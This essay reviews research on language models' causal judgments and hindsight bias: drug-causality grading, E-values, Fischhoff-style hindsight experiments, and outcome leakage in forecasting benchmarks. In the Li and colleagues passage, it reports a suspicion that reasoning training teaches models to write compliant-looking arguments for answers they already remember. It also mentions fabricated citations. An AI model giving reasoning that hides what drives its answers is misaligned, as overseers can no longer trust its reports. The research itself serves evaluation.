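These models are now two years old, but some of the same problems appeared in later work. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) had GPT-4o and o1 draw 15 causal diagrams for a study of statins and heart disease. Most of the usual risk factors appeared, but all 15 diagrams left out race, which is part of a standard risk score for the disease. In one run, four of the ten sources the model cited did not exist.

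*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on epidemiological tasks. Twenty of the 80 scenarios were negative controls, in which the right answer was that there was no causal relationship. Every model claimed a causal relationship in at least one of them. This shows that the models sometimes invent causes, but not how often, because even a model that handled 90% of such scenarios correctly would have only about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

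### Testing models on E-values

In *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026) took 11 associations from four published studies. They gave four models the effect sizes and the measured confounders, but not the E-value formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23.

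The models then had to rate how likely unmeasured confounding was to explain each result, choosing "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. The other three generally rated confounding a less likely explanation when the E-value was larger, which Xiang and colleagues count as a success. This pattern is weak evidence of judgment, though, because a model could produce it from the E-value alone.

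The models sometimes disagreed with the original researchers. Researchers who studied smoking and lung scarring thought it not very plausible that confounding could erase any of the three associations they found. For two of these, with E-values of 2.02 and 1.83, all four models answered "possibly". The models may have been better calibrated than the researchers or just overly cautious, and we can't tell which from the published conclusions.

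### Did the drug do it?

Drug-safety experts ask whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction, which is closer to the customer's question. Many use the World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) system, whose grades include "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". A "certain" grade requires a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. This is usually the closest a single case gets to meeting Hill's "experiment" consideration. Only 0.4% of the reports that US regulators released in 2024 contained a positive rechallenge.

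Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, built a test from 55 US reports containing 337 drug–reaction pairs. Three experts graded each pair, and the majority grade was treated as correct. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 and smaller versions of each then graded the same pairs under six styles of prompt. The models' agreement with the majority grade, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for agreement no better than chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.64. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.76 on a related measure.

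Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accuracy, 80%, but a model that always answered "unlikely" would have scored 61%. Gemini did worst on "possible", the grade for cases with incomplete information or competing explanations. It matched the experts on only 28% of these, moving 41% down to "unlikely" and 32% up to "probable". This grade matters most for testing whether models are misled by plausible stories, because it covers cases where the drug might have caused the reaction but something else might have too.

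Ha and colleagues also describe an earlier test on heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in which ChatGPT agreed with human experts 71% of the time and Gemini 53%. Their own test did not cover scoring systems such as the Naranjo algorithm, which adds up points for answers to fixed questions.

These figures don't measure how often a model was right about the drug, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without it. The experts missed their target for agreement in a first trial round and reached it only after discussing how to interpret the grades. Expert consensus is probably the best standard available for such cases, but a model that matched it perfectly would also make any mistakes the experts share.

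### Models as assistants and as critics

Alaa and colleagues propose using models as "co-pilots" that help researchers spot flaws while designing a study. Their paper sets out a research direction and does not measure how well such an assistant would work. In one illustration, they gave GPT-4 the text of a study that had linked statins to lower cancer rates, a finding that randomised trials later contradicted. They asked whether the design suffered from immortal time bias, which arises when researchers count a period in which the outcome could not have occurred. GPT-4 pointed to the study's definition of statin use, a plausible source of the problem.

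Without such a hint, GPT-4's responses were usually generic, and a researcher who already knows to ask about immortal time bias needs the assistant least. The illustrations also use well-known failures, so GPT-4 may have been repeating published criticism from its training data.

A model that looks for flaws in causal claims can also find too many. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"*, the risk analyst Tony Cox describes a project that uses language models to examine such claims about the health risks of exposures. EHN's *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* reports that the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, funds the tool. Critics fear it will automate an old tactic of casting doubt on pollution research.

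The source of the money doesn't determine whether the tool's criticisms are correct, but tests that reward caution do have a real weakness here, because anyone can say of any observational study that it may have missed a confounder. A user who keeps repeating this might talk a model out of a well-supported conclusion without offering any new facts. Hill objected to the armchair critic who says "you can't prove it, there may be such a feature". A model that doubts a causal claim should be able to name a likely confounder and give some reason to think it is strong enough to matter.

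## Experiments that disclose how things turned out

Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more likely or foreseeable to people who know that it happened. Psychologists measure it by giving one group of people a case without its ending (the foresight condition) and another group the same case with its ending (the hindsight condition). If they assign people to the groups at random, a large difference between the groups' probability estimates must come from knowing the ending. Researchers now run the same comparison on language models, and the results so far depend heavily on the wording of the question.

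### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and used to fighting in the mountains. The older British commanders were used to war on the plains, and their troops suffered from extremes of heat and cold.

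Each student divided 100% among four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read the passage with an extra sentence at the end that gave one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups read a different outcome, so most of their students were told a false one. Fischhoff asked all the students to judge by the information in the passage.

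He did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and with two clinical case histories, and ran two of the four cases twice with different students. This produced 24 comparisons between students who had read that a particular outcome happened and students who had read no ending. In all 24, the students told the outcome gave it a higher average probability, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Being told the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it, so an outcome that seemed 30% likely to students who had read no ending would seem about 46% likely to those told it had happened. The rise in the odds tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

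Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". Only 2.1% of the students who read an ending gave it a probability of 100%. But the ending students had read seemed more inevitable to them than the evidence in the passage justified, whether that ending was true or false.

The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who had read of a British victory gave this fact great weight, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory thought it rather irrelevant. This is probably how hindsight bias helps make a story plausible. Someone who knows that the shop closed will remember the empty parking bays, and someone who knows that it thrived will remember the people strolling past, although both were there in the spring.

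Fischhoff then tested whether people can undo the effect. He told new groups of students an ending, then asked some to answer as they would have without knowing it and others to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known it.

| What students who knew an ending had to estimate | Average rise | Reported outcomes that rose |
|---|---|---|
| The probability, judging by the passage | 10.8 points | 24 of 24 |
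| The probability they would have given without knowing | 9.2 points | 13 of 16 |
| The probability that other students gave without knowing | 8.7 points | 14 of 16 |

Trying to ignore the ending hardly helped, and the small reductions in the table could be due to chance. Fischhoff favoured the explanation that as soon as people hear an outcome, they fit it into everything else they know about the case without noticing. He also suggested that they may reason backwards from the outcome, like someone who solves a maze from the exit and doesn't see where they could have got lost on the way in.

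Jieying Chen and colleagues closely repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments in 2021 and found the bias again. Making people think about the outcomes that did not happen can reduce it, though not eliminate it. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues told neuropsychologists the supposedly correct diagnosis in a case and asked how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. For the shop, this would mean explaining how it could have survived before judging how likely it was to close.

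### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

"Hindsight bias" covers several effects that can occur separately. The customer may misremember having expected the shop to close. They may feel that the closure was bound to happen, or that the owner should have seen it coming. If the landlord had secretly decided in January to sell the building, the closure was nearly inevitable, but nobody else on the street could have foreseen it.

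Fischhoff and a colleague, Ruth Beyth, studied how knowing an outcome affects memory. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people to estimate the probability of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. More of the events they had called extremely unlikely took place than their estimates implied, but because they misremembered those estimates, they lost the chance to learn that they had been overconfident.

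The three effects can go in opposite directions. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* measured memory, foreseeability and inevitability in the same participants. Their memories of what they had expected moved 7.2 points towards the outcome, as hindsight bias predicts. But they rated the outcome 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable after learning it than before. Whether an experiment found hindsight bias in these people would depend on which of these it measured.

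Memory matters less for language models. In a new conversation, a model has no earlier estimate to misremember, and in a continuing one it can reread the estimate. Tests on models therefore mostly measure how likely an outcome seems in retrospect. They may not show whether a model would also blame the owner for failing to foresee the closure, though a user who asked for an explanation would probably conclude that the owner was to blame.

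### Hindsight in the text that models learn from

Models could pick up hindsight bias from the people who wrote their training text. Most accounts of an event come from people who know how it ended and choose their facts with that ending in mind. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers can check them for this bias. In 2018 Aileen Oeberst and colleagues compared versions written before and after a range of events. Most of the articles showed no sign of hindsight bias, but articles about disasters did. In a separate experiment, reading biased articles produced hindsight bias in people who had not known about the event.

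Such text could therefore be a source of the bias in models, but nobody has shown that it is. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one without the retrospective accounts, and giving both the same hindsight test. The disaster articles also suggest that the amount of bias in the text may vary by subject, so a model could show little bias about elections but much more about collapsed bridges.

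### When a changed estimate is reasonable

A higher estimate after the event can be correct, because outcomes are evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of shops on pedestrianised streets close within a year. Suppose also that half of all shops on these streets have heavy debts that outsiders can't see, and that 50% of the indebted shops close, compared with 10% of the others.

Out of a hundred shops, 25 with debts and 5 without will close. Someone who learns that a shop has closed can therefore infer a 25 in 30 chance that it had debts. Given their real finances, the closed shops had faced an average risk of closure in the spring of (25 × 50% + 5 × 10%) / 30, or about 43%. A question about how likely the closure was therefore has at least three reasonable answers, depending on what the question means.

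| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely was closure, going only by what outsiders knew in the spring? | 30% |
| How likely was closure, given the shop's real finances in the spring? | About 43% |
| How likely is it that the shop closed, given the news that it did? | Close to 100% |

Raising the estimate from 30% to 43% is right if the question is about the shop's real condition, because the closure is evidence about debts that nobody had seen. It is an error if the answer must rest only on what outsiders knew before the closure. A judge deciding whether the council acted carelessly needs the 30% figure, while an accountant working out what went wrong may prefer the 43%.

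Outcomes can also teach people about similar cases. Fischhoff imagined a judge who had seen four wars exactly like the one in Nepal, two of them won by the Gurkhas. On hearing that the Gurkhas had won a fifth, the judge could reasonably raise his estimate of their chances in that kind of war. Fischhoff conceded that his students might have been learning something like this from the outcomes, though he doubted it.

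*Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* takes the defence further. People are often unsure what probability they would have given an event beforehand. If they think their opinions tend to be right, learning that the event happened is a reason to think they would have given it a high probability.

The arithmetic is the same as for the debts. Suppose the customer thinks that in the spring they would have put the risk of closure at either 20% or 60%, with equal probability. Their best guess of their earlier estimate is then 40%. If their estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time, closure is three times as probable if they would have said 60%. Once they know that the shop closed, their best guess should rise to 50% (¼ × 20% + ¾ × 60%).

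In general, the justified rise is the variance of the earlier estimate divided by its average, so it grows quickly with uncertainty. In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked students what they would have said if they hadn't known the ending, and their answers rose by 9.2 points. The average probability for one of four outcomes is 25%, so a perfectly calibrated student could justify that rise if their uncertainty about their own earlier answer had a standard deviation of about 15 points. That is a lot of uncertainty, but it isn't absurd for a war the student had only just read about.

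The argument's weak point is that the people who made forecasts about Nixon's trips were poorly calibrated, so the outcomes were weaker evidence of what they had thought than the argument requires. The argument also defends only the students' reasoning, since their reconstructions of what people say without knowing the outcome were still wrong on average. With a language model, there is no need to guess, because a tester can ask in a new conversation that leaves out the outcome.

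### Twenty models from 2024

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test. It tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, for 30 biases in business settings, with 1,000 test cases per bias. All the models are now well out of date, but the design is still worth examining.

The hindsight test resembles Fischhoff's experiment on guessing what others thought. The prompt describes in words, without a figure, how independent evaluators judged a quantity. For example, they might think that few of a shop's customers will come back. The model then estimates the evaluators' figure on a scale from 0% to 100%. In a second version, the prompt also gives the true figure and says that the evaluators don't know it. The model counts as showing hindsight bias if this moves its estimate of their figure towards the true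 one.

Scores run from −1 to 1. A model would score 0.33 if giving it the true figure moved its answer from 30 points away from that figure to 20. The 20 models averaged 0.33, and a program that chose answers at random scored 0.01. Every model scored above zero, from 0.12 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.53 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Llama 3.2 1B's low score is weak evidence that it was less swayed by the true figure, since it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the study's tests.

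These results show that the true figure influenced the answers, but hindsight bias is only one possible reason. If the evaluators are competent, their estimate is probably near the true figure, so the true figure is good evidence of what they estimated and some of the shift towards it may be rational. The true figure could also act as an anchor, a number that pulls estimates towards it whether or not it is relevant. The same models scored an average of 0.39 on Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test. Running the hindsight test with evaluators who had only guessed, or with an extra number from an irrelevant source, would help to distinguish these explanations.

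### Opposite outcomes of the same situation

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran a more careful test on recent models, using 90 everyday situations from a public collection, each with two possible outcomes. In an invented example, someone leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a station, and the two outcomes are that a thief takes it and that the saddle gets wet. The outcomes need not exclude each other. Jhang disclosed each in turn and averaged the results. Using both outcomes matters because a very natural ending may already seem so likely that its estimate has little room to rise.

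Each prompt went to the model in a separate conversation, under one of four conditions.

| Condition | Does the prompt disclose the outcome? | What the model has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | No | How likely the outcome is |
| Set aside | Yes | What the prediction would have been, with an instruction to set the outcome aside |
| Reconstruction | Yes | What the prediction would have been, with no such instruction |
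| Confirmation | Yes | How likely the outcome is, in the same words as in foresight |

Jhang expected estimates to be higher in the set-aside condition than in foresight, as they were for Fischhoff's students. The estimates were lower in the four configurations that went forward to this test: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. Gemini's estimates fell by an average of 1.94 points at the low setting and 3.97 at the high one. Jhang had planned to test only for a rise, and so treats the falls as descriptive rather than confirmed. Both Gemini figures are also below five points, which Jhang had set as the smallest effect of interest before collecting the main data.

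Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, estimates were 3.93 points higher in Sonnet and 0.85 points higher in Gemini at the high setting. These are differences from the set-aside condition, so they don't measure hindsight bias, which is the difference from foresight. Gemini's set-aside estimates were 3.97 points below foresight, so its estimates without the instruction were still about 3.1 points below. Sonnet's set-aside estimates were at least 1.84 points below foresight at the confidence level that Jhang used, so its average without the instruction was at most about two points above foresight and may have been below it.

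These models may be overcorrecting. They have presumably read a great deal about hindsight bias, so an instruction to set the outcome aside may lead them to lower their estimates too far. Sonnet's result fits this explanation fairly well, since its estimates rose by almost four points when the instruction was removed. But most of Gemini's shortfall remained, which overcorrection could explain only if being asked for an earlier prediction were enough to trigger it.

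The wording could also be responsible. In the foresight condition, the model estimates how likely something is. In the other conditions, it estimates what a prediction would have been, a more unusual question that may draw more cautious answers whatever the outcome. Jhang's design can't separate this from the effect of the outcome, but a fifth condition could ask the unusual question without disclosing anything. Fischhoff's design offers another way, since each of his groups rated all four outcomes. A tester could disclose the theft in one condition and the wet saddle in another, then ask in identical words how likely the theft seemed.

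The situations come from a collection published in 2011, so the models may have seen them in training, together with the answers marked as correct. The foresight estimates would then be less of a fresh judgment. Prior exposure might explain why the outcomes had so little effect, but it is less clear why it would lower the estimates. Jhang lists prior exposure, the wording and random variation in the foresight answers as possible influences, but does not identify any of them as the cause.

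The answer format also mattered. Jhang asked the models for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. With this format, the gap between the set-aside and foresight conditions in Gemini at the high setting went from −3.99 points to +0.54, on the 89 situations with complete answers. The same model, situations and outcomes thus produced either a modest overcorrection or almost no effect. This is a good reason not to call hindsight bias, or its opposite, a fixed trait of a model based on a single prompt.

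The confirmation condition is a useful check on the others. The model is told that the outcome happened, so the right answer is close to 100%. A tester who mistook this question for a measure of hindsight bias would rate a model that answered perfectly as the most biased. Not all models answer perfectly. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased the average error of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 10.68 points and reduced Sonnet's by 4.19 points.

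The contrast with Fischhoff's students is still striking, because they could not ignore an ending when he asked them to. But his passage on the war contained a dozen separate facts, and the ending determined which of them seemed to matter. A situation described in a sentence or so has far fewer facts to reweigh. If hindsight bias works mainly by changing the weight given to evidence, short everyday items will tend to understate it. Giving current models long cases with evidence on both sides would be the fairest comparison.

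### Recognising hindsight and making use of it

A model may also need to detect hindsight bias in other people's writing, for instance when it summarises the news. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested this with 50 English news articles on subjects such as COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Two trained annotators marked passages likely to trigger any of nine biases in a reader, and a third person settled the final labels. The codebook separates hindsight bias from unfounded causal claims. In the shop example, it would distinguish "anyone could have seen the closure coming", which is about predictability, from "the car ban drove customers away", which is about cause.

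Under the final labels, 11 of the articles contained hindsight. Six models, each shown ten annotated examples, found it in an average of 7.5 articles. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six, found it in an average of only 1.7. It scored 0.13 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The other five models scored between 0.42 and 0.62.

The models made the opposite mistake with some other biases. For example, they found too much negativity bias, often marking passages that merely contained a negative word. Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models respond to surface cues rather than to what makes a passage misleading. Hindsight may be harder to spot because it has fewer obvious cues. A writer can make a closure seem inevitable through the choice and order of facts, without saying that it was.

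The scores are rough because they come from only 11 articles. The models also worked from one-line definitions, while the annotators had a full codebook. People found the task difficult too. The two annotators agreed fairly well on which articles contained hindsight bias, but they agreed less on which words expressed it than they did for any other bias. The task doesn't measure whether Opus itself would exaggerate the likelihood of an outcome, only whether it notices hindsight bias in someone else's article.

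Sometimes a model *should* use its knowledge of the outcome. Besch and Gerstenberg describe a scene in which Frank wants cooler air and Sally doesn't. The air conditioning would work better than the window, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Sally opens the window, and someone asks why. Before she acted, several things could have happened. Once people know what she did, they can infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, so they naturally take the question to be about why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

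Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same scenarios to four models. Views on what could have happened instead explained 67% of the variation in people's choice of contrast, 37% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the small Qwen2.5-7B. Llama 3.1 70B chose the contrast most popular with people in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10 and Qwen in 5, the number expected from guessing among three options.

The study used only 15 scenarios, and its models are no longer the best available. But it identifies a drawback of telling a model to disregard the outcome, since the outcome helps to show what the person is asking. A model explaining the shop's closure has to use the outcome to work out the intended contrast, then ignore the outcome when judging how likely the closure had seemed in the spring.

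### Endings hidden in medical records

So far, the ending has come in a sentence that a researcher could add or remove. In medicine, clues to the ending can be spread through the whole case. Doctors often write a patient's summary after they know the diagnosis, and they tend to mention the symptoms that turned out to matter, much as Fischhoff's students picked out different facts after reading different endings. A reader may therefore be able to infer the disease even if the summary never names it.

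*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) estimates how much easier diagnosis becomes when the case description includes hindsight. It compares four versions of the same 1,053 emergency cases: the kind of summary used in benchmarks, the history written at discharge, a reconstruction of what the record contained when the patient arrived, and only the patient's sex and main complaint. Models diagnosed patients much more accurately from the benchmark-style summaries than from the reconstructions.

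Some of the extra information in the summaries was available at the time. The reconstructions lack the history that a doctor would have taken on arrival, because the hospital database contains no notes from that moment. The gap in accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The study also found that hindsight in the text inflated the models' scores more than it changed their ranking. A hospital could still use such a benchmark to choose between models, but should not expect the same accuracy in clinical use.

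Hindsight can also enter when a model reviews decisions step by step. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines models that receive a patient's complete record and have to say what should have been done at an earlier point. It uses "hindsight reliance" to mean a decision that explicitly depends on evidence that did not exist yet, such as a scan from the following day. It distinguishes this from fabrication, where a model asserts a finding that the record lacks or contradicts. A reviewer who only checked the model's facts would miss hindsight reliance, because the scan is real.

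The count of such cases is a lower limit, since a model can be influenced by the scan without mentioning it. A tester could get closer to the full effect by changing only the later result and checking whether the model's earlier decision changes. In a related 2026 study, Misaki Matsuura and colleagues compared models' judgments of clinical timelines and, as Jhang reports, found that knowing the outcome shifted those judgments in the way hindsight bias predicts. So the slightly lower estimates in Jhang's everyday situations may not carry over to cases with a long record to reinterpret.

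When a decision depends on what people knew at the time, it is safest to cut the record off at that moment instead of asking the model to ignore what came later. Unlike a person who has already read the whole file, a model can start fresh with the shortened one. This works for an unknown patient or an invented shop, but not for a famous event whose outcome the model learned in training.

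## Tests on events whose outcome the model remembers

Suppose a real retail chain went bankrupt in 2018, and a tester asks a model to judge its prospects from its accounts up to 2017. The model's training data included the bankruptcy, so leaving it out of the prompt doesn't create a clean foresight condition.

Outcome leakage occurs when a model's memory of an outcome influences an answer that should use only earlier information. It can hide the bias that a hindsight experiment is meant to measure. Suppose a model would put the risk of a company's bankruptcy at 30% from the accounts alone, but says 70% because it remembers the bankruptcy, and 75% when the prompt also discloses it. The inevitability shift, which is the rise in the earlier probability when a tester discloses the outcome, appears to be 5 points when it should be 45. A model that remembers the outcome can therefore seem almost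 free of hindsight bias, because the memory affects both answers.

### Telling a model to forget

The same problem affects tests of forecasting, because it is much quicker to test a model on old questions than to wait for new ones to be settled. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). For a forecast of 80% that a shop will close:

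- If the shop closes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If the shop stays open, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A model that remembers the results can score close to zero without any skill at forecasting.

One popular workaround is simulated ignorance, telling the model to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. 201 of the questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' knowledge cutoffs, and 276 after the latest. The prompt told the models to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. If they could do this, they would score about as well on the older questions as on the newer ones, whose answers they didn't know.

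The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models remember them better. This is a problem for testing explanations, because the events people most want explained also tend to be in the news.

Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain why the models scored worse on the newer questions. Human forecasters found the two full sets about equally hard, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones (lower is better), while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last quarter of 2024, before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. General forecasting skill doesn't explain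 this gap, because DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither model could remember (0.23 against 0.21).

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this. Three of the nine models had extra training in reasoning, and 98.8% of their written reasoning contained no reference to later events, compared with 98.2% for the other six. The reasoning models' arguments were also more often logically consistent, yet the gap that remained after the instruction was larger for these models, at 0.097 against 0.067. Li and colleagues suspect that the extra training rewards a model both for looking compliant and for being right, so it learns to write an acceptable argument for an answer it already has. But the reasoning models could also just remember more, and Li and colleagues did not compare otherwise identical models with and without the extra training.

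Leakage is sometimes easy to see in a single answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and cited Turkish and Hungarian ratifications that came after the date in its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024, on the grounds that wars rarely stop so quickly. Li and colleagues present this as likely leakage too, but a sensible forecaster with no memory of 2023 could have given the same answer. This kind of leakage can be detected only in averages over many questions.

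### A crisis story under the wrong date

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tests whether a date alone can lead a model to use a remembered story in its answer. It uses 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, from January 2005 to June 2026, each containing only figures that were public at the time. For every snapshot, the model writes eight trading hypotheses that each predict a direction, and Jia counts how many are bearish, meaning that they predict a fall. The model sees each snapshot in four versions.

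| Version | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| True date | The figures, their date and other context from the period |
| Date alone | The figures and their date, without the other context |
| No date | The figures, without the date or anything that would identify it |
| False date | The figures, with a date shifted by five and a half years |

The main measure is the crisis–calm gap, which is the share of bearish hypotheses in 11 crisis months minus the share in 36 calm months. The crisis months come from the financial crisis of 2008–09, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022, and the calm months are all of 2013, 2014 and 2017. Some gap is reasonable even without dates, because economic figures look worse in a crisis.

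To find the effect of the date, Jia subtracts the gap in the no-date version from the gap in the date-alone version. Suppose 60% of a model's hypotheses are bearish for crisis months and 30% for calm months when it is given only the date, but 45% and 35% when it is given no date. The gap is 30 points with the date and 10 without, so the date adds 20 points.

For the false-date version, Jia sorts the same answers into crisis and calm months twice, first by the false dates and then by the true ones. The false-date effect is the gap under the false dates minus the gap under the true dates. It is positive if the model follows the label and negative if it follows the figures.

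| Generation | Effect of the date | Effect of a false date |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 (four models) | No clear effect in the three models where Jia could measure it | No clear effect in the two models where Jia could measure it |
| 2025 (five models) | 17 to 42 points in four, no clear effect in one | 24 to 50 points in four, no clear effect in one |
| 2026 (six models) | 14 to 33 points in all six | 16 to 45 points in all six |

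The table makes the difference between generations look more certain than it is. All four 2024 models are versions of Meta's Llama, and the three smaller ones did no better than chance at recalling past months' outcomes. The evidence that older models lack the effect therefore rests mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which recalled outcomes moderately well but showed no effect of the date. Jia also found no clear effect in a 2025 Qwen model but a 24-point effect in its 2026 successor of similar size. Newer training methods or more recent training text could explain this.

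The false-date result bears most directly on whether models separate evidence from story. A model given figures from years later under the heading "October 2008" could still predict a crash. In the most affected models, 86–100% of the answers mentioned the false year. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the largest effect, 49.5 points. It named the right year for only 20% of the undated snapshots from before its cutoff, so its crisis story came mostly from the label rather than from recognizing the year in the figures.

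Using a date this way can be reasonable. An analyst in October 2008 knew that Lehman Brothers had collapsed the month before and had good reason to be bearish regardless of the latest statistics. Jia acknowledges that the models may be drawing on more general knowledge of the period rather than remembering what the market did next. Still, the result clearly shows the models relying more on a remembered story than on the figures in the prompt when the two conflict.

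The size of the effects can depend on numerical precision. When Jia ran one Qwen model at a higher precision, the effect of the date fell from 19.3 points to 5.6, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The false-date effect fell less, from 18.1 points to 15.4.

### The same figures in 2008 and 2030

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) uses a false future date, for which the model has no outcome to remember. The prompt contains real US figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, a request for a forecast one year ahead, and an instruction not to use any knowledge from after a date three years before the figures. One version gives the true date, and the other gives the date as February 2030. A model that follows the instruction has the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be about the same.

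Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per version for each of 80 dates. All three models they tested, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed on all three economic measures. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic.

The figures for November 2008 included growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. The models usually identified the start of a recession when given the true date, but described inflation as the greater danger when the date was changed to 2030. DeepSeek often argued for a recession from the unusually low interest rate, without mentioning any real event from the period. Eliseev and Seleznev found this reasoning logical and hard to suspect of hindsight. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations would probably accept it, and only comparing them shows that the date determined which one the model gave.

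A model can also fail this test because it confuses the date of the forecast with the date after which it must ignore what it knows, or because its answers vary with the year for no good reason. To check the second possibility, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for various dates up to 2035. The differences were mostly much smaller than those between the true and fake dates, though Qwen3's growth forecasts also varied with the month.

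Another version of the test allowed knowledge up to the date of the figures, and the models failed that too. This version can't distinguish memories of later events from legitimate background knowledge, but some answers almost certainly relied on such memories. For example, Qwen3's inflation forecast for August 2008 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

### Why the instruction is hard to follow

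A model can ignore everything after a date only if it can identify when each fact became public. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet often couldn't. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth and revise it later. When asked for the revised figures, the model gave answers that resembled a blend of 59% revised figures and 41% first estimates. When asked for the first estimates, it gave answers that resembled a blend of 66% first estimates and 34% revised figures. A model that mixes early and later figures in this way will use some later information even when it tries to ignore it.

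It also made errors about publication dates. Crane and colleagues asked it to act as an analyst on each day of a 60-week period and name the latest available figure for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of the days, most of its answers for at least one indicator cited a figure that had not yet been published. The rate for any single indicator was below 7%, but the combined rate was higher because the errors for different indicators fell on different days.

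A third test looked for the influence of later events. Crane and colleagues told the model to ignore everything after a given quarter, then checked whether its errors about growth in that quarter were related to surprises in the next one. They found a relationship only after adjusting for other factors, and they call this evidence preliminary. They studied errors because an accurate forecast could come from forecasting skill rather than leakage.

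*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) first checked that models could recall an event, then told them to assume an earlier date and use no information from after it. One task asked for the exact date of events that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters. GPT-4o gave the right date 38% of the time when the assumed date was a week before the event, 9.5% when it was a month before and 3.5% when it was a year before. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro were 98%, 94% and 72%. These results may overstate the problem, because the questions describe the event as having already happened. A model that gives the date may be trying to answer a confusing question rather than failing to exclude later information.

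The instruction can also lead a model to replace the remembered outcome with a useless forecast. On a task about share prices, the instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 87% to 7%, but the average gap between the model's forecasts and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491.

*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) found a similar pattern. Average leakage was 40% when the assumed date was one day before the event and 27.9% when it was 30 days before. Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce leakage, but training models to check their answers against the assumed date worked better.

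### Good forecasts and inevitable endings

Outcome leakage makes forecasts look too good, but it doesn't prove that a model will overstate how inevitable an event was when explaining it. A model that remembers the retail chain's bankruptcy might put the risk at 90% when asked for a forecast from the 2017 accounts. That would earn a Brier score of 0.01, better than the 0.49 for a forecast of 30% made without knowing the outcome. When asked to explain the bankruptcy, the same model might still correctly say that, until a lender pulled out, most analysts had expected the chain to survive.

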